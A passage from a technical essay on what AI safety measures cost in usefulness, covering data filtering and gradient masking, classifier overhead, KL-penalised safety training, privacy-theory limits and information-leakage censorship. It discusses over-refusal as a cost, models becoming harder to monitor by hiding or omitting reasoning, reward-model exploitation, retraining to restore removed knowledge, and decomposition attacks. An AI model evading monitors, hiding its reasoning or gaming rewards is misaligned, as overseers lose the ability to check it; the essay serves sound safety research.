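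Masking is attractive because it tolerates labelling mistakes. A filter misses any biology that appears in an article about something else, and the model learns it as usual. In a separate experiment on children's stories, Shilov and colleagues found that once labelled examples had established what the reserved parameters were for, unlabelled text on the unwanted subject still mostly changed those parameters.

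The penalties were calculated by training unmodified models with 34, 64, 125 and 254 million parameters and fitting a separate curve for each group of subjects.

| Method | Penalty on biology | Penalty on medicine, chemistry and environment | Penalty on general knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% or 6% |
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |

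A large penalty on biology is the aim, but any penalty in the other two columns is an unwanted side effect. The paper gives masking's penalty on general knowledge as 5% in some places and 6% in others. The difference may come from rounding, or from mixing the share of compute lost with the extra compute needed to make up for it (a loss of 5.4% takes 5.7% more compute to recover).

The filters have negative penalties on general knowledge because every model trained for the same number of steps. When a filter removed biology articles, more articles on history, geography and culture took their place, so the filtered models trained more on those subjects than the baseline. This surely explains why the penalties are negative, but replacing 3.7% of the text gives the other subjects only about 4% more training, which seems too little for a gain of 10%. The model may also have had more capacity for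 other subjects, or the fitted curve may be slightly off.

A developer who already filters should use the filtered model as the baseline for masking. On general knowledge, the masked model is worth 95% of the original compute and the weakly filtered model is worth 110%, so switching from the weak filter to masking would reduce effective compute by about 14%.

The benefit of switching is hard to see in the table because percentages near 100 look similar. A penalty of 95% leaves the model with the biology knowledge of an unmodified model trained on 5% of the compute, while a penalty of 99% leaves it with that of one trained on 1%, a fivefold difference. The 1% figure is less certain because the smallest unmodified model used about 1.8% of the largest one's compute, so Shilov and colleagues had to extrapolate.

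They also measured how much biology text an attacker would need to restore the missing knowledge by further training. The masked and strictly filtered models each took 92 million tokens to reach the unmodified model's loss on biology, and the weakly filtered model took 85 million. By this measure, masking protects only 8% better than the weak filter. A model treated with a standard unlearning method after training took just 13 million tokens.

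Masking could also produce two models from one training run. Vetted users would get a full version that keeps the reserved parameters, and everyone else would get a restricted version without them. With the settings in the table, the full version had a penalty of 85% on biology, so vetted users would have gained little. With looser settings, the penalty was 30% for the full version and 88% for the restricted version. Filtering can't produce both versions without more training on the missing text.

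### Slowdown factors

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, report the same comparison as a ratio, $C/C'$, which they call the compute slowdown. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping related biology, using models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. One approach removed whole documents, and another replaced individual medical tokens with a placeholder.

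For the largest models, token removal gave a more than 7,000-fold slowdown on medical text, compared with about 30-fold for document filtering. As penalties, these are 99.99% and 97%, which makes the difference look small. Exam scores would also have hidden much of the difference, because both kinds of filtering left the models near chance on two medical exams.

The 7,000-fold figure for token removal probably relies on extrapolation. Compute-optimal training increases the amount of text in proportion to the number of parameters, so compute grows with the square of model size. A model with 61 million parameters would then use about 1/890 of the compute of one with 1.8 billion. To find an unmodified model that had used 1/7,000, Rathi and Radford would have had to extend their curve by another factor of eight in compute. The 30-fold figure is well inside the range they tested, and it seems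 safe to say that token removal causes a slowdown of at least several hundredfold.

Rathi and Radford trained models with 521 million parameters at filter thresholds that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For any given loss of medical knowledge, filtering tokens reduced knowledge of biology less than filtering documents did. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only about half of the tokens in them were medical, so document filtering also removed a lot of non-medical text.

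Slowdowns grew with model size. This happens when the filtered models' loss falls more slowly with compute, with an exponent $\beta_f$ smaller than β. The slowdown is then proportional to

$$C^{\,1-\beta_f/\beta}.$$

If $\beta_f$ were half of β, a hundred times more compute would make the slowdown ten times larger. A slowdown factor therefore applies to only one size of model. Recovery would also take more compute. With the same exponents, a filtered model with a slowdown of 30 would need 900 times its original compute to match the unmodified model on medicine.

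The filter itself uses compute, but only once. Rathi and Radford's classifier consists of two small models that process the text in opposite directions, each with 224 million parameters. By the usual rule of thumb, processing a token takes two operations per parameter and training on it takes six. Labelling the data would add about 8% to the compute needed to train a model with 1.8 billion parameters, but only 0.15% for one with 100 billion. Filtering only the later part of the data would save some of this compute, but starting 40% of the way through training made the filter about ten times less effective.

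### Costs that recur with every answer

Filters on a deployed model use compute on every request. The filters that Sharma, Tong and colleagues described in *Constitutional Classifiers* added 23.7% to the compute needed to answer requests. To compare this with a training penalty, the developer needs to know how the model's lifetime compute divides between training and answering requests. If half goes on answering requests, the filters add about 12% to the total, and if nine tenths does, they add about 21%.

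The later system, Constitutional Classifiers++, reduces the overhead with two stages. A cheap classifier checks everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more expensive one. If the first stage costs a share $a$ of the main model's compute, the second costs $b$, and a share $f$ of exchanges goes on to the second, the overhead is

$$a + fb.$$

With invented values of 1% for $a$, 25% for $b$ and 5% for $f$, the overhead is 2.25%, compared with 25% for running the second-stage classifier on everything. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra compute instead of causing a refusal, so the developer can make that stage very sensitive. Anthropic reported a fortyfold reduction in compute compared with a single classifier that reads the whole exchange. The 23.7% overhead is for a different classifier, so dividing it by 40 wouldn't give the new system's overhead.

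Monitoring AI agents can take more compute than filtering chat, because agents write so much. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) note in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that language models now commonly review an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. A monitor a tenth of the agent's size that reads everything the agent writes would add roughly 10% to the compute.

### The price of readable reasoning

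The running cost can also include switching to a different model. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang et al., 2026) calls a model monitorable if a monitor can predict some property of the model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated, from evidence like its written reasoning. The reasoning needn't include every step. For example, a model multiplying two long numbers can leave out 2 × 2 = 4, because the monitor can fill in that step.

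OpenAI researchers introduced the underlying tests in December 2025 and found that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Developers can therefore replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller model that reasons for longer. The smaller model can be just as capable and easier to monitor, but it uses more compute overall.

In an invented example, a model with 100 billion parameters solves a problem in 1,000 tokens, and one with 40 billion needs 5,000 tokens to be equally accurate. Compute per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so the smaller model uses twice as much compute. By Leike's measure, the readable reasoning has a tax of 100%. The monitor also has five times as much text to read, and the user probably waits longer. Trading parameters for tokens is only possible while some smaller model can match the larger one. If the large model is already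 reasoning at length on the hardest problems it can solve, there may be no smaller model that can match it, however many tokens it uses.

Newer results make the option look less dependable. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang and colleagues, November 2026) examines two abilities that could make a model's reasoning less informative: solving problems without writing any reasoning down, and controlling what the written reasoning reveals. Some changes in architecture and lower perplexity after pretraining improved the first ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase the second. Wang and colleagues call these imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they scale.

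Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so extra training compute lowers it. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) presents further evidence that models with lower perplexity are better at reasoning without writing, and recommends that every leading company publish the relationship for its own models. The evidence is mostly a correlation across models that also differ in size, data and age. If the link is causal, though, an intervention that raises a model's loss on general text would also make it less able to reason without writing, so someone who relies on reading its reasoning might consider the compute penalty partly a benefit.

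The evidence on training is less consistent. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that larger models were somewhat better at controlling their written reasoning, but that this ability fell quickly with longer reasoning and with more training after pretraining. Reinforcement learning is a large part of that later training, and the November work found that it can have the opposite effect. The details of the training probably matter, so a cost of readable reasoning measured on 2025 models may be wrong for current ones. Taylor and colleagues, who test frontier models before release at the UK's AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

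A developer might use extra compute once, during training, instead of for every answer. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra training stage that rewards the model when its reasoning carries information about its output. The stage needs no labels or monitor, so the model doesn't learn to please a particular monitor. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less informative, for example because earlier training had compressed it, and monitorability improved in all three. If this works on frontier models, the extra compute, averaged over all answers, would shrink as usage grew, unless the training also made the reasoning longer.

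Making a model easier to monitor may also make it less capable. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports only a weak and variable relationship between capability and monitorability, but one small model that became highly monitorable after training on instruction following lost a substantial amount of performance. Longer reasoning also doesn't guarantee that a monitor can use it. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports failures on tasks that the model couldn't do without writing out its reasoning. Its experiments took about 5,000 hours on high-end chips, so even measuring monitorability uses a noticeable amount of compute. Under its scoring method, a model could get a perfect score by listing every possible factor as an influence on its answer. Longer reasoning can likewise look more informative because it mentions more factors.

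### Equivalent samples

Privacy researchers measure lost usefulness in a similar way. An agency can publish synthetic data, which are artificial records that a statistical model generates to resemble the real ones. Researchers rate a synthetic file by the number of real records that would be equally useful. They measure how the error of an analysis falls as the number of real records grows, run the same analysis on the synthetic file, and find the number of real records that gives the same error. If a classifier trained on 10,000 synthetic records makes as many mistakes as one trained on 2,000 real records, the synthetic file is equivalent to 2,000 real records. The compute penalty is calculated the same way, with compute in place of records.

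When the noise in Duncan and colleagues' file of 200 incomes had a variance of 0.21, the file's utility for estimating an average was 165. The incomes themselves had a variance of 1, so a sample of 165 undistorted incomes would have estimated the average equally well. The noise was therefore equivalent to losing 35 records, or about 17% of the file.

Shilov and colleagues use this kind of measure for what they call leakage. In the experiment on children's stories, they tried to remove Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish, but left a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. The masked model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, which is 0.7% of the unlabelled amount, so the leakage was 0.7%. A filter that missed the same text would have 100% leakage, because the model would learn from all of it. On the R-U map, this measure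 is an equivalent sample for the risk axis, where smaller is better.

The size of the equivalent sample depends on the analysis, and for some analyses it stops growing as the noisy file gets larger. At the same noise level, noise in the explanatory variable alone makes an estimated slope about 17% too small. If the true slope is 1 and the remaining scatter has the same variance as the explanatory variable, a real sample of about 33 records has a typical error of the same size. A noisy file of a million records estimates the slope no more accurately than those 33, because extra data can't remove the bias caused by the noise.

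### Losses that no budget restores

AI models can have losses of this kind, and the compute penalty doesn't reveal them. Calculating the penalty means finding an unmodified model that is as bad as the modified one, and such a model nearly always exists, whether or not the modified model could ever catch up. For example, a masked model has a penalty of 99% on biology, but training it with a hundred times more compute by the same method wouldn't make up for the loss. Most of the extra biology would go into the reserved parameters, and the developer would delete it at the end.

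Adding training compute doesn't reduce over-refusal. A biologist whose questions trigger a filter would be no better off if the model behind it were ten times larger. A penalty based on average loss can also fail to show the removal of a rare skill, as KL divergence can.

Loss on ordinary text is also a poor measure of what safety training does, because that training is meant to move a model away from predicting ordinary text. A chat model can have a higher loss than the raw model and still be much more useful. Researchers could instead fit curves of benchmark scores against compute, but scores near chance or near the maximum hardly change with compute, so they can't be reliably converted into an amount of compute.

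Most of the available penalties come from small models. Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia model had 254 million parameters and Rathi and Radford's largest had 1.8 billion, far fewer than frontier systems have. Shilov and colleagues also note that biology made up a larger share of their text than dangerous material would in a real training set, and that their models were too small to test for dangerous abilities. In their experiments, leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging but covers a narrow range. Rathi and Radford caution that the trend for filtering could reverse, because a capable enough model might learn from the few examples the filter misses, or from a document a user pastes into the conversation.

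Extrapolating a curve from small models can make a harmless intervention look harmful. Suppose the fit on small models gives a β of 0.05, and the true value is 0.045. A model with 1,000 times more compute would then have a loss 3.5% above the prediction. Anyone who used the prediction as the baseline would conclude that the intervention had wasted half the compute, even if it had done no harm. Training an unmodified model at full size for comparison would avoid this error, but few developers would pay for a second frontier training run just to measure a filter's effect.

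## What does rate-distortion theory add?

A measured frontier can't rule out a better method. Rate-distortion theory, which the mathematician Claude Shannon developed for data compression, can sometimes show the best that any method could do. Privacy researchers have used it to derive limits on disclosure, and a common form of safety training has a closely related formula.

Suppose a sender observes $X$ and passes on $Z$, an imperfect copy. A distortion function $d(X,Z)$ gives the size of the error. The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ is the average amount by which seeing $Z$ reduces uncertainty about $X$. Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues (2022), in *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning*, define the rate-distortion function in essentially this form:

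$$R(D) = \min_{Z:\ \mathbb{E}[d(X,Z)]\le D} I(X;Z).$$

It is the least information that the sender must pass on to keep the average error at or below $D$.

Let $X$ be the toss of a fair coin, and let the error be 1 if the copy is wrong and 0 if it is right. For $D$ up to one half,

$$R(D) = 1 - H(D), \qquad H(D) = -D\log_2 D - (1-D)\log_2(1-D).$$

A perfect copy takes 1 bit per toss. If the receiver tolerates 10% errors, the requirement falls to $1 - H(0.1) = 1 - 0.469$, or about 0.53 bits. Sending four tosses out of five and letting the receiver guess the fifth also gives 10% errors, but it takes 0.8 bits per toss. Codes that handle long runs of tosses together can get arbitrarily close to 0.53 bits, but no code can do better. Once the receiver has the copy, the only remaining uncertainty is whether each toss was copied wrongly. With a 10% chance of error, that uncertainty is at most 0.469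 bits per toss, so the copy must supply at least the other 0.53.

### Limits on disclosure

Sankar, Rajagopalan and Poor (2011), in *Utility-Privacy Tradeoff in Databases*, treat publishing a database as a kind of lossy compression. They measure the loss of utility as the average distortion of the public attributes, and privacy as the uncertainty about the private attributes that remains after someone has seen the published file. They prove a limit on how much privacy any way of altering the data can give at a given distortion, and construct a method that reaches that limit.

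For one public and one private attribute that follow a joint normal distribution, the least possible leakage is

$$L(D) = \frac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{1}{(1-\rho^2)+\rho^2 D/\sigma^2}$$

bits per record, where σ² is the variance of the public attribute and ρ is the correlation between the two. In Duncan and colleagues' example, σ² was 1, and with a noise variance of 0.21 a well-informed snooper's expected squared error was about 0.17, which is $D$. If ρ² is 0.5, the noisy incomes leak 0.38 bits about the private attribute, compared with 0.5 bits for the exact incomes. Nobody can find a cleverer way to alter the incomes that has the same error and leaks less, because normally distributed noise already reaches the limit.

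The best method for a list of names is quite different. Sankar and colleagues show that it replaces rare names in the published file with common ones, which resembles what statistical agencies already did with outliers.

The earlier *An Information-theoretic Approach to Privacy* (Sankar, Rajagopalan and Poor, 2010) described maximising privacy as equivalent to passing on as little information as the required utility allows. The later paper corrects this, because a compressor that takes only the public data into account may discard harmless parts and keep the parts that reveal the secret.

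*Information-Theoretic Privacy with General Distortion Constraints* (2017) gives an example. Each person has a public and a private yes-or-no attribute, both evenly split, and the two differ for a share $q$ of people. A publisher who may change a share $D$ of the public values must leak at least $1-H(q+D)$ bits per person, a limit that falls to zero when $D$ reaches $0.5-q$. With $q = 0.2$, the unaltered values leak 0.28 bits. Flipping a random 10% of them reduces this to 0.17. Flipping the same number, but only for people whose two attributes agree, reduces it to 0.12, which is the limit. A publisher who had tested only random flips would know from the limit that a better method existed.

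*Privacy Against Statistical Inference* (du Pin Calmon and Fawaz, 2012) restated the problem for a single release instead of a very long file. The goal is to find the alteration that leaks the least information about the private data while keeping distortion below a ceiling. The problem is convex, meaning that any local minimum is also the global minimum, so standard software can compute this minimum for any small enough dataset.

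The "privacy funnel" of Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues (2014), in *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel*, measures usefulness in bits as well. With private data $S$, public data $X$ and published data $Y$, it is

$$\min\ I(S;Y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad I(X;Y) \ge r,$$

where $r$ is the amount of useful information the publisher wants to keep. This version isn't convex. Makhdoumi and colleagues start from the exact data and repeatedly merge the two published values whose merger reduces leakage most, as long as enough useful information remains. They don't guarantee that the result is the best possible, so it is another achieved point and not a limit. In some cases the limit is zero. *Bottleneck Problems* (2020) calls this perfect privacy, where the publisher releases something useful that carries no information about the private attribute.

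### What the limits assume

These limits assume that the distribution of the data is known, and they apply to averages. Sankar and colleagues acknowledge that an average may not be good enough in a case like an HIV database, where every individual needs strong protection.

Suppose that 5% of people in a file have an illness and the publisher accepts errors in 1% of records. The method that leaks the least information on average, 0.21 bits per record, hardly ever marks a healthy person as ill, so a record marked "ill" is correct 99% of the time. Randomly flipping each record with a 1% chance leaks more on average, 0.24 bits, but a record marked "ill" is then correct only 84% of the time. Random flipping is still the better method by the standard of differential privacy, with an ε of 4.6 instead of 7.5.

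The conflict disappears when every possible dataset is equally likely, as with fair coins. In that case, *On the Relation Between Identifiability, Differential Privacy and Mutual-Information Privacy* (Wang, Ying and Zhang, 2014) shows that one method can be best by both standards. For a single coin with a 10% error rate, that method is randomised response, with an ε of ln 9, or about 2.2.

A small ε doesn't guarantee low leakage either. Du Pin Calmon and Fawaz prove this with a noisy count. For example, a disease might infect either everyone or no one in each of 100 villages of 100 people, with every number of infected villages equally likely. At ε = 0.1 the noise has a standard deviation of about 14, so rounding the published count to the nearest hundred gives the true count about 99% of the time. The published count leaks at least 5.6 bits, and would leak more if there were more villages.

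Sankar and colleagues described differential privacy as strictly stronger than their own standard, but they assumed that records are independent. The claim can't hold in general if there are examples like the villages, where records are strongly dependent. *Privacy-Aware Mechanism Design* (2011) gives a bound that fits both independent and dependent records. If someone already knows everyone else's data, a differentially private output can add at most ε nats of information about the remaining person. In the villages, the neighbours' data already reveals whether that person is infected, so the output adds nothing.

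*An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (Sarwate, Calmon and colleagues, 2025) traces such differences to what each theory assumes. Rate-distortion theory needs a distribution for the data, while differential privacy must hold for every dataset. The best noise differs too. In rate-distortion theory, normal noise is best for normally distributed data and squared error. For a single release under pure differential privacy, the best noise has a staircase-shaped density, and for a very large number of releases it has a spiky density that researchers call the cactus.

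A rate-distortion limit on harm from an AI model would need a distribution of requests, but attackers choose their requests after seeing what works. In AI, rate-distortion theory has been more useful for deriving training formulas than limits on risk.

### Safety training with a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning often rewards a model for good answers and penalises it for moving away from the reference model. For a given request, let $r(y)$ be the safety reward for answer $y$ and let β be the weight of the penalty. Training then tries to maximise

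$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,D(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The best possible policy, meaning the best distribution over answers, is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute this formula into the objective, which becomes $\beta\ln Z - \beta D(\pi\Vert\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is zero only when π equals π*. The strength parameter is β, and a smaller value lets the reward change the model more.

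Suppose the reference model gives an unsafe answer 10% of the time, and the reward is 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one. The formula multiplies the odds of a safe answer by $e^{1/\beta}$.

| Unsafe answers after training | β that produces this | KL divergence from the reference model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | infinite | 0 nats |
| 5% | 1.34 | 0.017 nats |
| 1% | 0.42 | 0.071 nats |
| 0.1% | 0.21 | 0.100 nats |
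| 0% | approaches 0 | 0.105 nats |

The divergence for the 1% row is $0.01\ln(0.01/0.1) + 0.99\ln(0.99/0.9)$, or 0.071 nats. Removing unsafe answers entirely requires a divergence of $\ln(1/0.9)$, or 0.105 nats. Some unsafe answers remain for any β above zero.

The last column is a lower bound for every training method. Any method that reduces unsafe answers to 1% must move the model by at least 0.071 nats. It reaches this minimum only if it leaves the relative chances of the various safe answers unchanged, and likewise for the unsafe ones. A method that also changed the model's tone or vocabulary would move it further. Subtracting 0.071 from the measured divergence therefore gives the part of the change that the safety goal didn't require.

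But the limit depends on how unsafe answers are distributed across requests. The table assumes a 10% chance of an unsafe answer on every request. Suppose instead that a tenth of requests are harmful, and that the model complies with 99.9% of those and is always safe on the rest. Reducing the overall share of unsafe answers to 1% then takes at least 0.59 nats, averaged over all requests. This is eight times as much as under the table's assumption, even though the model's behaviour on harmless requests needn't change.

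### Three formulas with the same shape

The best rate-distortion channel and a well-known tool of differential privacy also weight each output by an exponential.

| Method | Weight given to each output | Where the starting distribution comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best rate-distortion channel | $p(z)\,e^{-s\,d(x,z)}$ | The average output, which the optimisation itself determines |
| Training with a KL penalty | $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ | The reference model |
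| Exponential mechanism | $e^{\varepsilon u(x,t)/(2\Delta)}$ | Usually all outputs equally likely |

In the first row, $s$ is the strength parameter. In the coin example it is ln 9, which makes a correct copy nine times as likely as a wrong one. *Information-Theoretic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Mir, 2013) connects differentially private mechanisms to rate-distortion theory and the principle of maximum entropy. The shared shape arises because, among all distributions that reach a given average score, the exponential one is closest to the starting distribution in KL divergence.

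In training with a KL penalty, the divergence measures how much training has changed a language model's responses, whereas the rate in compression measures how much information passes from input to output. Arumugam and colleagues describe research that treats a policy as a channel from situations to actions and limits how many bits can pass through it. With very few bits, the policy acts much the same in every situation, and with more, it approaches the best action in each. Arumugam and colleagues link this research to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. But a language model's reference already responds to the user's request, so a trained model could use every detail of the request and still have a divergence of zero, if it responded just as the reference does.

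The exponential mechanism is for choices where adding noise makes no sense, such as picking one item from a list. Ligett (2016), in *Exponential Mechanism, Private Data Release*, credits it to McSherry and Talwar (2007). Suppose a hospital wants to name the more common of two diseases, which have 60 and 50 patients. Each disease's score $u$ is its number of patients, and one person can change a score by at most Δ = 1. At ε = 0.5, the mechanism is $e^{2.5}$, or about 12, times as likely to name the first disease as the second, so it names the first 92% of the time.

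The exponential mechanism's privacy guarantee comes from Δ, the most that one person's data can change an output's score. Changing one person's data changes each output's weight, and the sum of the weights, by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon/2}$, so no output's probability changes by more than a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$. In safety training, one person's data can affect both the reward and the reference model, and neither effect has a built-in limit. If the reference model has memorised a phone number and the reward neither favours nor penalises phone numbers, the trained model can still output it.

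The model would have a privacy guarantee in some special cases. If the reference model used no private data, the rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the model follows the formula exactly, a single answer is differentially private with respect to the data behind the reward, with ε at most 2/β. At β = 0.42 this bound is 4.8, already a weak guarantee, and for a thousand answers it adds up to 4,800.

The KL penalty can't provide the missing guarantee. Sarwate and colleagues explain that KL divergence is the average of the privacy loss, the logarithm of how much more likely an output is with one dataset than with another. Pure differential privacy limits that loss for every output. The penalty in safety training also compares the model before and after training, rather than two models trained with and without one person's data.

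### Reward against KL divergence

A developer can plot reward against KL divergence. Varying β in the formula traces the frontier, which is the highest reward possible at each divergence. A simpler method, best-of-n sampling, draws $n$ answers from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest reward.

In the earlier example, best-of-2 gives an unsafe answer only when both candidates are unsafe, which happens 1% of the time. It therefore reaches the 0.071-nat limit exactly. It also doubles the compute for every answer, so its tax is 100% by Leike's measure but almost zero by KL divergence.

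Most reward models give finer scores than safe or unsafe. If no two answers ever tie, the divergence of best-of-n from the reference model is

$$\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The next table assumes that rewards follow a normal distribution and gives them in standard deviations above the reference model's average. The highest possible reward at a divergence of $K$ nats is then $\sqrt{2K}$.

| Answers sampled | KL divergence | Average reward with best-of-n | Highest possible reward at that divergence |
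| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.64 nats | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 1.84 nats | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| 100 | 3.62 nats | 2.51 | 2.69 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 nats | 3.24 | 3.44 |

Best-of-n gets more than 90% of the possible reward in every row, so a better training method could gain little on this chart. But the reward comes from a model that imitates human judgment, and a higher reward doesn't always mean a better answer.

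Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the difference in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels are expensive, so they used a large reward model as the "gold" standard and trained smaller proxy models on its judgments. They then optimised answers against the proxies. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell, which they called over-optimisation. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed roughly

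$$d(a - b\,d) \ \text{ for best-of-}n, \qquad d(a - b\ln d) \ \text{ for reinforcement learning},$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy and the method. By the first formula, the gold score peaks at $d = a/2b$ and is back where it started at four times the peak's KL divergence. Larger proxies postponed the decline. Reinforcement learning moved the model much further than best-of-n did for a similar gain. Adding a KL penalty didn't give a better gold score at the same divergence, so in their experiments it worked much like stopping the training early.

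A policy can exploit large errors in the reward even when its KL divergence from the reference model is small. Suppose one answer in a million gets a reward of 1,000 by mistake. Raising that answer's probability to 1% adds 10 to the average reward, with a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved more generally that if large errors in the reward are common enough, some policies have a very high reward and a small KL divergence without being any better than the reference model. The reward models they examined did not appear to have errors of this kind, but they warned that future sources of reward might.

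Best-of-n has a similar weakness. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that when $n$ is large, it can select answers that score well because of errors in the reward. The paper proposes a more cautious way of choosing among the samples that doesn't get worse as their number grows. The chart of reward against KL divergence can't show this problem, so developers have to check the answers against something other than the reward they trained on.

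### Does distance mean lost capability?

Using KL divergence as the cost axis assumes that a model loses capability as it moves away from its reference. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, supports part of this. If the average divergence on some set of requests is $K$ nats, the success rate on those requests can change by at most

$$\sqrt{K/2}.$$

The bound holds for any pass-or-fail test on the same kind of requests, but it is loose. At 0.071 nats it allows a change of 19 percentage points. It rules out a loss of more than one point only if the divergence is below 0.0002 nats, and above 2 nats it doesn't rule out any loss. Divergence also adds up over the tokens of an answer, so a model that diverges by only 0.002 nats per token reaches 2 nats after 1,000 tokens.

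Distance can also be a poor measure of loss. The invented model that greeted every user had a large divergence but lost no skill, while the one that lost a rare skill had a tiny divergence. The lost skill doesn't contradict the inequality, because the average success rate over all requests barely changed.

Experiments suggest that distance can still be a useful warning. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained models on new tasks, either by reinforcement learning or by imitating example answers. When the two methods did about equally well on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved more of the old skills. The KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, predicted how much a model forgot. This is good evidence for the premise within that kind of training, but most of the new tasks involved learning a skill rather than suppressing a behaviour.

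The evidence from safety training is less favourable. Niu and colleagues' restriction on the direction of training kept more of the safety gain than a KL penalty did, as one would expect if the direction of a change matters as well as its size. A developer who knows only the KL divergence can't tell whether a model has changed because it now refuses to help with weapons or because it can no longer do algebra.

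## Does safety have to cost usefulness?

Experiments show how much usefulness particular methods lost, but a better method might have lost less. A cost is *forced* if no method could reach the same residual risk without it, and *avoidable* if some method could. Let $U_0$ be the usefulness of the unprotected model, $U$ the usefulness that one method kept, and $U^*(r)$ the most that any method could keep at residual risk $r$. Then

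$$U_0 - U = \underbrace{\big(U_0 - U^*(r)\big)}_{\text{forced}} + \underbrace{\big(U^*(r) - U\big)}_{\text{avoidable}}.$$

Nobody knows $U^*(r)$, but every good method puts a lower bound on it. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) compares RMU, an unlearning method, with token inoculation, which marks hazardous knowledge instead of erasing it. On Phi-4-14B, an open model, RMU cut accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 75.8% to 29.7%, but also cut average accuracy on ordinary subjects from 73.2% to 52.0%. Token inoculation cut accuracy on the hazardous questions to 22.1% and left the average on ordinary subjects at 74.1%, so all of RMU's 21-point loss was avoidable. Token inoculation also beat RMU on both measures in three of the other four models.

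This comparison assumes that the provider keeps the model's weights private. Token inoculation isn't meant to stop an attacker who has the weights, so a developer who publishes them can't conclude that RMU's loss of usefulness was avoidable. Whether such a loss is avoidable depends on which attackers the developer has to stop.

Proving that a loss of usefulness is unavoidable means showing that no method could prevent it, including methods nobody has invented. Researchers have tried to do this with privacy theory and geometry.

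### A limit on what answers reveal

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who pieces together a forbidden answer from permitted ones. In the paper's experiments, this approach generally revealed more dangerous knowledge than a standard jailbreaking method.

They measure the danger by how much the attacker learns. Let $p_0$ be the attacker's confidence in the correct answer to a forbidden question before talking to the model, and $p_1$ the confidence afterwards. The impermissible information leakage is

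$$p_1 \ln\frac{p_1}{p_0}.$$

The logarithm alone is the same for a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% as for a rise from 10% to 90%. Multiplying by $p_1$ makes the second leak a hundred times as large, which makes sense because an attacker who is 0.9% sure still knows almost nothing.

A censorship mechanism changes the model's responses so that the expected leakage stays below a limit ε for every attacker and every question under consideration. Glukhov and colleagues' example borrows from randomised response, the survey technique. With probability $t$ the system gives the model's normal answer, and otherwise it returns something that reveals nothing, such as an empty message. If the worst possible question leaks $L$ nats when the model answers normally, the expected leakage is at most $tL$, so the system can use

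$$t = \min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{L},\,1\right).$$

If the worst-case leakage is 2 nats and the limit is 0.1, the model is allowed to answer 5% of the time. The next table shows how much this percentage depends on the attacker the developer assumes.

| Confidence before | Confidence after a normal answer | Leakage | Share of requests the model may answer at a limit of 0.1 nats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
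| 10% | 90% | 1.98 nats | 5% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.02 nats | 100% |
| 90% | 95% | 0.05 nats | 100% |
| 1 in a million | 90% | 12.3 nats | 0.8% |

The third attacker might be someone who has already found the answer with a search engine. The fourth started with no knowledge and is probably the least able to use the answer, but has the largest leakage. A developer who wants to cover every conceivable attacker has to include people like this, and $t$ then approaches zero.

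The limit also has to cover repeated questions. If ten questions share the limit of 0.1 nats, each can leak only 0.01 nats, and the model can answer each one only 0.5% of the time. A legitimate researcher who asked all ten would have a 95% chance of getting no answers.

Even 0.5% may be too generous. Glukhov and colleagues' bound on total leakage is the sum of the separate limits plus a term for the dependence between answers. Suppose one answer gives a random number and another gives the sum of that number and a safe's combination. Neither answer alone reveals anything about the combination, but together they reveal it. The extra term is zero if, for example, the answers are independent given the attacker's initial beliefs, but that is a strong assumption when the attacker is looking for answers that fit together.

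The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because it covers only the average. If 1,000 attackers each ask the 2-nat question once, about 50 get the complete answer. Dwork and colleagues rejected this kind of random full disclosure for personal records, and it seems no more acceptable for weapons.

The conclusion that legitimate users keep only 5% of the model's usefulness needs four premises:

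1. The system must hold expected leakage below the limit for every user, including the worst attacker.
2. It can't tell attackers from legitimate users.
3. It uses the same answering rate for every question.
4. A withheld answer is worth nothing.

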